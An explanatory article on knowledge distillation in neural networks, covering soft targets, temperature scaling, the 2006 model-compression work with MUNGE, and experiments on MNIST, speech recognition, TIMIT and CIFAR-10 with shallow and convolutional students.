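# Knowledge distillation and dark knowledge: can a small network recover what a large one has learned?

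## What is knowledge distillation, and what does it mean to copy a function?

In knowledge distillation, a small neural network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger, already trained one (the teacher). The teacher can also be an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions. Large networks and ensembles tend to predict well, but they need a lot of memory and take a long time to answer, so a smaller replacement is useful for running a model on a phone or serving it to millions of users. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) defines distillation as replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it, and adds that basic questions about how far such replacement can go remain largely open.

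The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Geoffrey Hinton also coined the phrase "dark knowledge" for the information in the relative probabilities that a teacher assigns to wrong answers. He argued that this information helps the student generalise, or predict correctly on data outside its training set.

### Networks, probabilities and losses

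A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list of numbers. A small network with one hidden layer does this in two steps:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

z = W₂h + b₂

Each entry of h, a hidden unit, is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Each entry of z is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant. The weights and constants in W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are the parameters, usually written together as θ. Bigger networks stack more layers of the same kind. The speech-recognition network in Hinton and colleagues' experiments had eight hidden layers and about 85 million parameters.

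In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the final numbers z are the logits, one raw score per class. Logits can be negative and can add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In words, each class gets a share of the total in proportion to the exponential of its score. If a network gives an image the logits 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the probabilities come out at about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the differences between logits matter here: adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities as they were. (In distillation it is common to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before this step, which makes the probabilities more even.)

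Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is. For classifiers the usual one is cross-entropy, which compares a target distribution p with the network's distribution q:

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is large when q puts little probability on classes to which p gives a lot. An ordinary training label is a hard target, meaning that p is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The formula then reduces to −log q for the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.17 if the image shows a cat and about 2.17 if it shows a dog. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

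The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a close relative:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p, p)

The KL divergence measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The entropy of p, H(p, p), depends only on the target, so when the target is a fixed teacher's distribution, a student that lowers its cross-entropy with the teacher lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The divergence is not symmetric. For example, if the teacher's probabilities are those for the cat picture and the student's are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, KL(teacher‖student) is about 0.057 and KL(student‖teacher) is about 0.068.

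All of this applies to language models too, because a language model is a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words and pieces of words. It computes a logit for every token, and the softmax converts these logits into a probability for each possible next token. The model generates text by picking a token, adding it to the input and classifying again.

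### What the student trains on

*Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) describes the method in general form. The teacher is a fixed function t(x), the student is a function f(x | θ), and the aim is to find θ such that t(x) ≈ f(x | θ). What counts as a good approximation depends on the loss, such as the cross-entropy between the two outputs, and on the source of inputs p(x), which may be a stored dataset or any procedure that generates examples on demand. Each training step draws some inputs, runs both models on them, measures the discrepancy and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it.

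The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student trains to match the teacher. These inputs don't need hand labels, because the teacher supplies the targets. But the choice of inputs matters a great deal, because the student gets no correction on any others. Papamakarios points out that a student much simpler than its teacher cannot in general match it everywhere, and the hope is for a close match in the region that users care about. For a classifier of handwritten digits, that region is a tiny part of the space of possible greyscale images, most of which look like static.

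Pruning and quantisation shrink a network by working directly on its parameters. Pruning removes connections or whole units that have little effect on the result, and quantisation stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Distillation instead trains a separate model on the teacher's outputs, and this model can have a different architecture.

### Model compression in 2006

Hinton and colleagues credit an earlier version of the strategy to Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Cristian Buciluă, Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published it in 2006 in a paper called "Model Compression". They begin the abstract, which FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge* reproduces, by observing that the best classifiers of the time were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models. Such ensembles were too big for a handheld organiser or a hearing aid, and too slow for a company like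 Google that has to classify very many items.

These ensembles came from earlier work by the same group. In *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained thousands of models with different learning algorithms and settings, then repeatedly added the model that most improved the ensemble's performance. In *Model Compression*, a talk on this research, Caruana (2007) compared ten learning methods on nine performance measures. No single method did best on all nine, and ensembles of models selected from the ten methods did much better. However, these ensembles were too complex for many applications.

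The 2006 paper used an ensemble of this kind as the teacher and a neural network as the student, on eight two-class problems. According to Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination*, the student performed comparably with the ensemble while being "1000 times smaller and 1000 times faster". They also report that the student, itself a single model, did considerably better than the best individual model in the ensemble.

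Later accounts differ on what the student had to match. Hinton and colleagues write that Caruana's group used the logits as targets. Bodensteiner (2020), in *Knowledge distillation*, a master's thesis that builds on the 2006 method, describes the targets as hard class predictions. In either case, a problem with two classes has only one wrong answer per input, so a student cannot learn from the relative sizes of the teacher's outputs for different wrong answers. If the 2006 students gained something from their teachers, it must have been something other than this information.

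One candidate is the sheer number of examples. A student needs many inputs to pin down the teacher's function, and for tables of, say, medical or census records there may be few real ones to spare. Drawing each column at random within its range is a poor substitute, because most of the rows that result are unrealistic. The 2006 paper instead introduced an algorithm called MUNGE, which Bodensteiner describes step by step:

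1. For each example in the dataset, find its nearest neighbour, the other example most like it.
2. Go through the columns one at a time, and with a chosen probability alter the values that the two examples have in that column.
3. If the column holds categories, swap the two values. If it holds numbers, give each example a new value drawn from a bell curve centred on the other's old value.
4. Save the altered dataset, return to the original, and repeat until there are enough synthetic examples.

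The code in the blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE* sets the standard deviation of the bell curve to the distance between the two values divided by an adjustable constant. For example, if a row has 0.5 in some column, its neighbour has 0.6 and the constant is 2, the row's new value is drawn from a curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The synthetic rows therefore stay near real ones, and starting each round from the original data keeps them from drifting further away with each round. The teacher then labels all the synthetic rows.

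MUNGE performed well against much newer techniques. *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) compressed a random forest of 500 decision trees into a single tree, and compared MUNGE with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network trained to produce realistic synthetic data. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. On the Evergreen dataset, the single tree reached 0.879 with MUNGE's data and 0.882 with the GAN's. On MAGIC, it reached 0.918 with both. The experimenters tuned MUNGE's settings on the test set, which somewhat inflates its scores.

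The same experiments give some idea of how much the teacher contributes. On Evergreen, a single tree scored 0.731 with ordinary training and 0.856 when trained on the same inputs with the forest's outputs as targets. With GAN inputs, it came close to the forest's own 0.889. On MAGIC, the synthetic data that had helped so much in compression harmed or barely improved a student trained without the teacher, so the extra inputs were useful because the teacher had labelled them.

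### Knowledge as a mapping

In the 2006 set-up, the teacher was a mixture of different kinds of model and the student was a neural network. They had no parameters in common, so the student cannot have learned by copying the teacher's parameter values. Nine years later, Hinton and colleagues wrote more generally that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its trained parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the model could change its form and keep its knowledge. They proposed a more abstract view, in which the knowledge is a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors. Two models of different sizes or kinds can implement the same mapping.

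They also had a practical reason for wanting two models. They observed that many insects have a larval form suited to feeding and a quite different adult form suited to travel and reproduction, whereas machine learning used nearly the same model for training and deployment, although the two have very different requirements. Training has to extract structure from very large and repetitive datasets, but it need not happen in real time and can use an enormous amount of computation. A deployed model has to answer quickly and with little computation. It therefore makes sense to train a cumbersome model, if that is the easier way to find the structure, and then transfer what it has learned to a small one. Caruana had made much the same case, in a passage that FastML quotes, for separating the models that learn from the models that deliver the learned function.

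The mapping view is appealing because it turns a vague question into one that researchers can test by running two models on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. But adopting it means counting only the mapping from inputs to outputs as knowledge, which leaves out how a network gets from one to the other.

### What "recovered" can mean

The claim that a student has recovered its teacher can mean that it matches the teacher's accuracy, giving the right answer equally often on some test set. It can mean that the student matches the teacher's outputs, returning the same probabilities for every input, including those the teacher gets wrong. Or it can mean that the student also matches the teacher's internal computation, reaching those outputs by the same intermediate steps.

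Accuracy is an average, so it can hide differences between individual predictions. Suppose a teacher and a student each classify three pictures of cats as "cat" or "dog".

| Picture | Teacher's probability of "cat" | Student's probability of "cat" | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | both |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | teacher only |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | student only |

Both models get two of the three pictures right, so their accuracy is equal. They agree only on picture A, and even there the teacher is nearly certain while the student is close to guessing. Bodensteiner notes that in compression generally, two algorithms can perform equally well on average and still predict differently on single observations.

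High accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. If each is right on 95 per cent of a test set, they can give different answers on at most 10 per cent of it, which happens when they never err on the same example. This limit applies only to the models' top answers, not to the probabilities they give other answers or to their behaviour on inputs unlike those in the test set.

No experiment can verify that a realistic student network gives the same outputs as its teacher on all inputs, because there are far too many possible inputs. Researchers can instead measure fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a chosen sample of inputs.

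Even if a student matched its teacher's outputs on every input, it might compute them differently. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both give the same answer for every n, so no one could tell them apart from their answers alone. Networks that perform the same internal computation give the same outputs, and networks that give the same outputs are equally accurate on any test, but the reverse is not guaranteed in either case.

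The standard distillation loss compares only the outputs of the two models on the transfer set, so it doesn't directly constrain the student's hidden layers. Some later variants do constrain them. Cerqueira and colleagues cite 2014 work by Romero and others in which the student also learns to mimic the teacher's internal representations. Without an added term of that kind, any resemblance between the two models' computations has to be a by-product of matching the outputs.

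## What do a teacher's wrong answers tell a student?

In standard distillation, a student learns from its teacher only through the teacher's output probabilities. When a good classifier is confident, one probability is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. Hinton and colleagues argued that the small probabilities contain much of what the teacher has learned.

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct class. It doesn't specify how the network should divide the rest among the wrong classes, but the network divides it very unevenly. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a trained network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times its chance of being a carrot. The ratio between these probabilities reflects which things the network treats as similar, and so how it is likely to respond to pictures outside its training set.

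They argue that users want a network that is right about new data, but training can only score it on data already in hand. Training directly for good generalisation would be better, but this requires information about the correct way to generalise, which is normally missing. A teacher that generalises well can provide that information. For example, an ensemble often generalises well because it averages many different models, and a small network trained to generalise in the same way should do better on test data than one trained normally on the same examples.

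The similarities also differ from one example to the next. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed. Both have the same ordinary label, but the teacher's outputs show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. *Dark knowledge*, the slides for a talk by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on this work, gives the example of a picture of a dog. The ensemble's probabilities are 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", 10⁻⁶ for "cow" and 10⁻⁹ for "car", so a cow is a thousand times more likely than a car.

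The slides also give a rough measure of how much more a soft target can convey. A hard target that picks one of N classes carries at most log N bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes. A soft target for ten classes contains nine independent numbers. According to *Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020), the information in hard targets grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. The information in soft targets about how the teacher generalises grows in proportion to the number of classes, so there is little to transfer when there are only two.

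They tested whether a teacher is more useful when it gives probabilities for more wrong answers per picture. They sorted the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, into two groups of five and trained networks to tell only the groups apart. A small student reached 89.1 per cent accuracy with hard targets and 90.1 per cent with ordinary distillation. They then trained a teacher to split each group into five subclasses, without giving it any labels for the subclasses. A student that matched this teacher's ten subclass probabilities reached 91.4 per cent, about as good as a network trained on the ten true labels (91.3 per cent).

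The similarities also seem to hold across networks. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compared the softened outputs of smaller and larger teachers on randomly chosen pictures from several datasets. The larger teachers spread probability more evenly across the wrong classes, but which classes were closer to the right one was largely the same across teacher sizes.

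### Raising the temperature

Small probabilities have little effect on the loss, even when their ratios are informative. Suppose a teacher gives the picture of the BMW the logits 12 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and −6 for "carrot" (these numbers are invented). The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.99995, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of "garbage truck" is about 3,000 times that of "carrot", but both are close to zero.

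A student with the two wrong answers reversed, with logits of 12, −6 and 2, gives a BMW a higher probability of being a carrot than a garbage truck. Yet the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and this student's is only about 0.00036. A second student with the two wrong answers in the correct ratio but a probability of 0.998 for "BMW" has a divergence of about 0.0018, five times as large. Training on these targets would therefore do more to correct the second student's trivial lack of confidence than the first student's serious error about what BMWs resemble.

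Hinton and colleagues' solution is to divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 8 the teacher's logits become 1.5, 0.25 and −0.75, and the probabilities become about 0.72, 0.21 and 0.08. The order of the classes is the same, but all three probabilities are now large enough to affect the divergence noticeably. If the reversed student's logits go through the same softened softmax, the divergence rises to 0.13, more than 350 times its value at T = 1.

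| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot | Divergence for the reversed student | Divergence × T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00036 | 0.00036 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.0020 | 20.3 |

Higher temperatures eventually make the divergence itself small again, because both models' outputs approach an even split. The last column corrects for this.

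### The full objective

When the true labels of the transfer set are available, Hinton and colleagues found that it helps to train on them as well. The student then minimises a weighted average of two cross-entropies:

L = α T² H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − α) H(y, q(1))

Here p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the hard target, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. For each example, training goes as follows:

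1. Run the teacher, divide its logits by T and apply the softmax to get the soft target.
2. Run the student, do the same with its logits, and calculate the cross-entropy with the soft target.
3. Take the same student logits at a temperature of 1 and calculate the cross-entropy with the true label.
4. Combine the two terms and adjust the student's parameters.

The finished student uses a temperature of 1.

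Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a much smaller weight on the hard term than on the soft one. They kept the hard term because a small student typically can't match the soft targets exactly, and it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. But Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that test accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, rose as they shifted weight to the soft term. They dropped the hard term for most of their experiments.

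The factor T² keeps the balance between the soft and hard terms steady when the temperature changes. Without it, the gradient of the soft term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T², while the gradient of the hard term does not change. Raising the temperature from 5 to 10 would then also cut the teacher's influence to about a quarter, and an experimenter could not tell which change had affected the result.

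### From probabilities to logits

The 1/T² comes out of the gradient, which also shows what distillation does at very high temperatures. Write vᵢ for the teacher's logits and zᵢ for the student's. The soft cross-entropy for one example, without the T² factor, is

C = −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ, where log qⱼ = zⱼ/T − log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Raising zᵢ slightly changes log qⱼ at a rate of (1 − qᵢ)/T if j is the same class as i, and −qᵢ/T if it is any other class. Since the teacher's probabilities add up to 1, the sum simplifies to

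∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

Training lowers the student's logit for a class if the student assigns that class a higher probability than the teacher does, and raises it if the student assigns a lower one. The gradient for this update contributes the first factor of 1/T.

The second appears when T is large compared with the logits. For a small number ε, exp(ε) is close to 1 + ε, so with N classes

qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

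and the same holds for pᵢ with v in place of z. Hinton and colleagues then assume that each model's logits average zero on every example. Both sums disappear, which leaves

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (NT²)

This is the gradient of Σᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)² / (2NT²), so at high temperatures distillation amounts to matching the two models' logits by least squares. The logit matching that Hinton and colleagues attribute to Caruana's group is a special case of distillation. In the BMW example, the reversed student's logits are off by 8 for two classes, so the last column of the table approaches (8² + 8²)/6, or about 21.3, as T grows. At T = 100 it is 20.3.

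The assumption about averages can fail. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so nothing in the soft loss keeps the student's average at zero. Kim and colleagues found that this average moved further from zero as the temperature rose. Without the assumption, the high-temperature limit contains an extra term that cancels any difference between the two models' averages, so the student matches the gaps between the teacher's logits but not necessarily their level. When Kim and colleagues trained five students to match the raw logits directly, including their level, the students were 0.03 to 0.45 percentage points more accurate than when trained in the high-temperature limit.

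Kim and colleagues also worked out the opposite limit, in which T approaches zero. The softmax then puts all its weight on the largest logit, and the suitably rescaled gradient depends only on whether the two models have the same top answer. The temperature therefore sets how much of the teacher's output the student has to match, from the top answer alone to the entire list of logits.

### Very negative logits

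At moderate temperatures, logits far below the average have little effect on the loss, and Hinton and colleagues saw both a benefit and a drawback in this. The benefit is that these logits may be mostly noise, because the teacher's own training hardly constrained them. If the carrot's logit were −16 instead of −6, the teacher's training loss on that picture would change by only about 0.000000015. Yet training a student to match logits by least squares would give this arbitrary gap of 10 as much weight as the gap of 10 between the BMW and the garbage truck. The drawback is that some very negative logits may carry real information about what the teacher has learned.

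Hinton and colleagues tested which effect is larger and found that it depends on the size of the student. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, students with 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at all temperatures above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. This is probably because a student too small to learn everything the teacher's outputs contain does better when it doesn't use capacity on the least reliable part.

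Kim and colleagues' results over a larger range of temperatures suggest that the information is worth keeping. Their smallest student scored 72.68 per cent on CIFAR-100 with hard targets. With soft targets, it scored 72.90 per cent at a temperature of 1, 74.88 at 5, 75.15 at 20 and 75.51 as the temperature approached infinity. But when the dataset contained wrong labels, low temperatures did better than direct logit matching, as expected if a close match also copies the teacher's noise. *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss* (2024) treats the neglect of small logits as a defect and adds a loss based on class rankings to compensate.

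There is no agreed best temperature, even for image classifiers. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, tried nine temperatures from 1 to 40 with different teachers, students, optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters) and training lengths. With stochastic gradient descent, a common optimiser, low temperatures did better in short runs and high ones in long runs. In most of their longest runs, accuracy rose with temperature up to about 10 and then levelled off. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), which trained students on blends of pairs of images, found that accuracy varied little above a temperature of 4 and fell slightly as the temperature rose to 10.

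Frank and Davis's success with high temperatures is striking because their soft targets were almost flat. At a temperature of 10, the top class's probability was less than 0.01 higher than the others, and the lowest classes differed by less than 0.0001. To check whether such small differences mattered, they kept the teacher's largest few probabilities and shuffled the rest at random among the remaining classes. They concluded that even the tiny differences give the student useful information about how the classes are related.

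Researchers have usually distilled language models with the temperature left at 1. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, raised it for a student with 0.1 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion. They scored answers to instructions by their overlap with reference answers. The student's average score over three benchmarks rose from 19.70 to 25.53, while the teacher scored 28.19. When they swapped the teacher and the student in the KL divergence, the gain was only 0.49, so the benefit of a higher temperature also depends on the loss.

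### Handwritten digits

Hinton and colleagues first tested distillation on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, and the smaller network had two of 800. They trained the teacher with dropout, which leaves out randomly chosen hidden units at each step and works somewhat like averaging a huge number of networks that share their weights. They also shifted the teacher's training images by up to two pixels in each direction.

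| Network | Training | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1,200 units per layer | hard targets, dropout, shifted images | 67 |
| Small network, 800 units per layer | hard targets only | 146 |
| Small network, 800 units per layer | hard targets and soft targets at T = 20 | 74 |

Distillation thus cut the small network's errors by 72, nearly closing its 79-error gap with the teacher. The distilled network trained on the original images, without shifts or dropout. Hinton and colleagues infer that the soft targets passed on some of what the teacher had learned from shifted digits, even though the transfer set contained none.

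The table has no row for a small network trained on hard targets with dropout and shifted images, so it shows that soft targets can replace these techniques, but not that they are better. The drop from 146 errors to 74 is far too large to be luck, but the difference of seven errors in 10,000 between the student and the teacher is too small to show that either is more accurate. We also can't tell from the counts whether the student's 74 errors are on the same images as the teacher's 67.

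### The missing 3

If soft targets describe how classes resemble each other, a student might learn something about a class from pictures of other classes. Hinton and colleagues tested this by leaving every image of a 3 out of the transfer set, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to that class on images of other digits.

The student made 206 errors on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. Most of the errors came from the bias for the 3, the constant that the network adds to that class's logit for every image. The transfer set contained no 3s, so "3" was never the right answer and the learned bias was much too low. When Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, with only 14 on 3s. The student then classified 98.6 per cent of the 3s correctly but made 22 more errors on other digits.

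Another student, trained on a transfer set of only 7s and 8s, got 47.3 per cent of the test set wrong. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced the error rate to 13.2 per cent.

In both cases they chose the correction that gave the best result on the test set, so the corrected scores are somewhat optimistic as estimates of performance on new data. The student never trained on a 3, but labelled images of the missing digits still played a part in its recognising 3s, because without them, or some other knowledge of how common 3s are, nobody could have found the right correction.

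However, the correction can't account for most of the effect. A bias adds the same amount to the score for "3" on every image, so it carries no information about what a 3 looks like. If the student had not already scored 3s higher on "3" than it scored other digits, raising the bias would have made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Even before the correction, the first student got 877 of the 1,010 3s right, or 87 per cent, and the second got 52.7 per cent of the test set right. Since 7s and 8s make up only about a fifth of the test set, at least two-fifths of the second student's answers on the eight missing digits must have been correct.

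Müller and colleagues did a related experiment on MNIST and reported no such correction. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and a teacher had learned to split each group into five subclasses. They removed all information about which group was more likely and trained a student only on the relative probabilities within each group. The student still learned to tell the groups apart, with an error rate of 2.06 per cent, compared with 1.57 per cent for a network of the same design trained on the group labels. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) tested the source of the information more directly. Removing a class from the training examples did little harm, but erasing it from the soft targets of the other classes badly hurt accuracy on that class.

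The effect was much weaker with photographs. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher using about 10,000 training images from only some of the ten classes.

| Classes in the transfer set | Student's accuracy on all ten classes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19.56% |
| 4 | 34.50% |
| 6 | 46.08% |
| 8 | 58.94% |
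| 10 | 71.24% |

A student that recognised every picture from two classes and none from the other eight would score 20 per cent, so the first row gives no evidence that the student learned anything about the missing classes. But Nayak and colleagues report no bias correction, and the MNIST results suggest that a low bias can hide much of what a student has learned.

Another of their experiments suggests that the student probably doesn't need pictures of a class to learn it. They used a transfer set of street-view house numbers and photographs from categories that don't occur in CIFAR-10, chosen to spread the teacher's top answers more evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With random alterations to these images, such as rotations and added noise, the student reached 79.13 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.78 per cent for a student distilled on the original training images. Balancing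 the teacher's answers this way generally improved the results, often by a wide margin. A transfer set seems to need a range of inputs that brings out all of the teacher's answers, whether or not they are correct.

### Speech recognition

MNIST is a small and easy dataset, so Hinton and colleagues also tried distillation on a version of the speech recogniser in Android's voice search. For each short frame of sound, the network gave probabilities for 14,000 possible states of speech, and another program turned these probabilities into words. The training data contained about 700 million examples from 2,000 hours of spoken English.

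They trained ten such networks from different random starting points, averaged their predictions, and distilled the ensemble into one network of the same size as each member. The distillation loss combined the cross-entropy with the ensemble's predictions and the cross-entropy with the correct labels (the hard targets), with a relative weight of 0.5 on the second.

| System | Frames classified correctly | Word error rate |
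|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled single network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept 1.9 of the 2.2 percentage points of frame accuracy that the ensemble gained over a single network. It also matched the ensemble's word error rate, but that was an improvement of only 0.2 percentage points, or about 46 words in a test set of 23,000. The distilled network was the same size as the single network, so a network of that size must be able to represent a better function than ordinary training had found.

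Hinton and colleagues also trained the same network on only 3 per cent of the data, about 20 million examples. With hard targets, test accuracy peaked at 44.5 per cent and then dropped sharply, so they had to stop training early. By then the network classified 67.3 per cent of its training frames correctly, a sign that it had fitted peculiarities of the small sample. With soft targets, test accuracy settled at 57.0 per cent without early stopping, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 22.8 points to 8.4.

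The teacher for this run was the single network with 58.9 per cent accuracy, which had trained on the full dataset. The student trained on only 3 per cent of the recordings, but it learned indirectly from the other 97 per cent through the teacher's outputs. In their slides, Hinton and colleagues describe soft targets as a very good regulariser, something that keeps a network from fitting accidents of its training data. They say this is because soft targets stop the network from becoming too sure of its answers and because each example constrains the weights more. Only the second effect depends on what the teacher learned about how the wrong answers are related, and the experiment did not separate the two.

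## Why can a small network copy a function it could not learn from the data, and when is it too small?

Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment showed that a network can be large enough to represent a better function than ordinary training finds. A network's architecture fixes the set of functions it can represent, one for each setting of its parameters, and training can stop well short of the best one.

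George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any decision boundary if the layer is large enough. The proof doesn't establish how large the layer must be for a real task, or whether training will find the right parameters. Distillation is a way to investigate both questions. If a student network copies an accurate function, networks of its size can represent that function, even if they fail to learn it from labels. A failure to copy the function is weaker evidence that the network is too small, because the training method may be at fault.

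### Shallow students

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) used this reasoning to test whether accurate networks need many layers. They ran their main experiment on TIMIT, a collection of spoken English with 462 speakers in the training set and 24 in the final test set. The networks assigned short frames of sound to phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.

The teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input, so it can detect a pattern wherever the pattern occurs. The students had one hidden layer and no convolution, and they learned to match the ensemble's average logits by least squares. Ba and Caruana had no extra recordings for a transfer set, so they reused the 1.1 million training frames without their labels.

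| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | labels | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | 12 million | labels | 21.9% |
| Convolutional, four hidden layers | 13 million | labels | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks (teacher) | 125 million | labels | 18.5% |
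| One hidden layer, 8,000 units (student) | 12 million | teacher's logits | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units (student) | 180 million | teacher's logits | 20.0% |

The students also had 250 linear units between the input and the hidden layer, which made training much faster. These units add no real depth, because two successive linear steps are equivalent to one.

Trained on labels, a shallow network did no better with 15 times as many parameters. Training on the teacher's logits instead lowered the larger network's error rate by 3.6 percentage points. The smaller student did about as well as a three-layer network with the same number of parameters, and the 0.3-point difference between them is too small to rank them on 24 speakers. A single hidden layer of that size can therefore represent a function about as accurate as the three-layer network's, even though training on labels didn't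 find one.

The teacher had trained on the same 1.1 million frames, so everything useful in its logits came from those frames. Ba and Caruana concluded that a better algorithm should be able to train accurate shallow networks directly on the original data. Training a teacher and then copying it is already such an algorithm, though they called it awkward.

"Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?" suggests several reasons why the teacher's outputs are easier to learn from than the original labels. Some TIMIT speech frames are mislabeled, and the teacher may correct them. It may also smooth over regions where the pattern in the true labels is too complex to learn from the available examples. The teacher's outputs also show which sounds it has trouble distinguishing. Shallow networks trained on the labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate function.

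Neither student matched the teacher ensemble, although the larger student had more parameters than the whole ensemble. Ba and Caruana attributed the gap to a lack of unlabelled data. When they used more accurate teachers, students with 8,000 and 160,000 units both kept improving, so neither seemed to have run out of capacity.

### Students without convolution

The evidence was weaker for photographs. In preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10, networks without convolution did badly at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave their shallow students one convolutional layer. They also added a million unlabelled images to the transfer set. The student's error rate was 14.2 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent for a similar network trained on labels and 11.0 per cent for the teacher, an ensemble of four networks. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to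 be Deep and Convolutional?* that this student had about 30 times as many parameters as a single deep network from the ensemble.

Urban's group, which included Caruana, repeated the experiment with a better teacher and smaller students. The teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each, reached 93.8 per cent accuracy. The transfer set was made up of randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured versions of the training images. The group searched automatically over learning rates, layer widths and other settings for every kind of student, because a poor result might only mean poor training.

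| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million | Same design trained on labels (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% | – |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% | – |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% | – |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 84.6% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
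| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Distillation helped every convolutional design, and it helped the shallowest most. But no student without convolution reached 75 per cent accuracy, and adding layers helped these students little. A student with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters did slightly better than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of what a student can copy unless the architecture stays the same.

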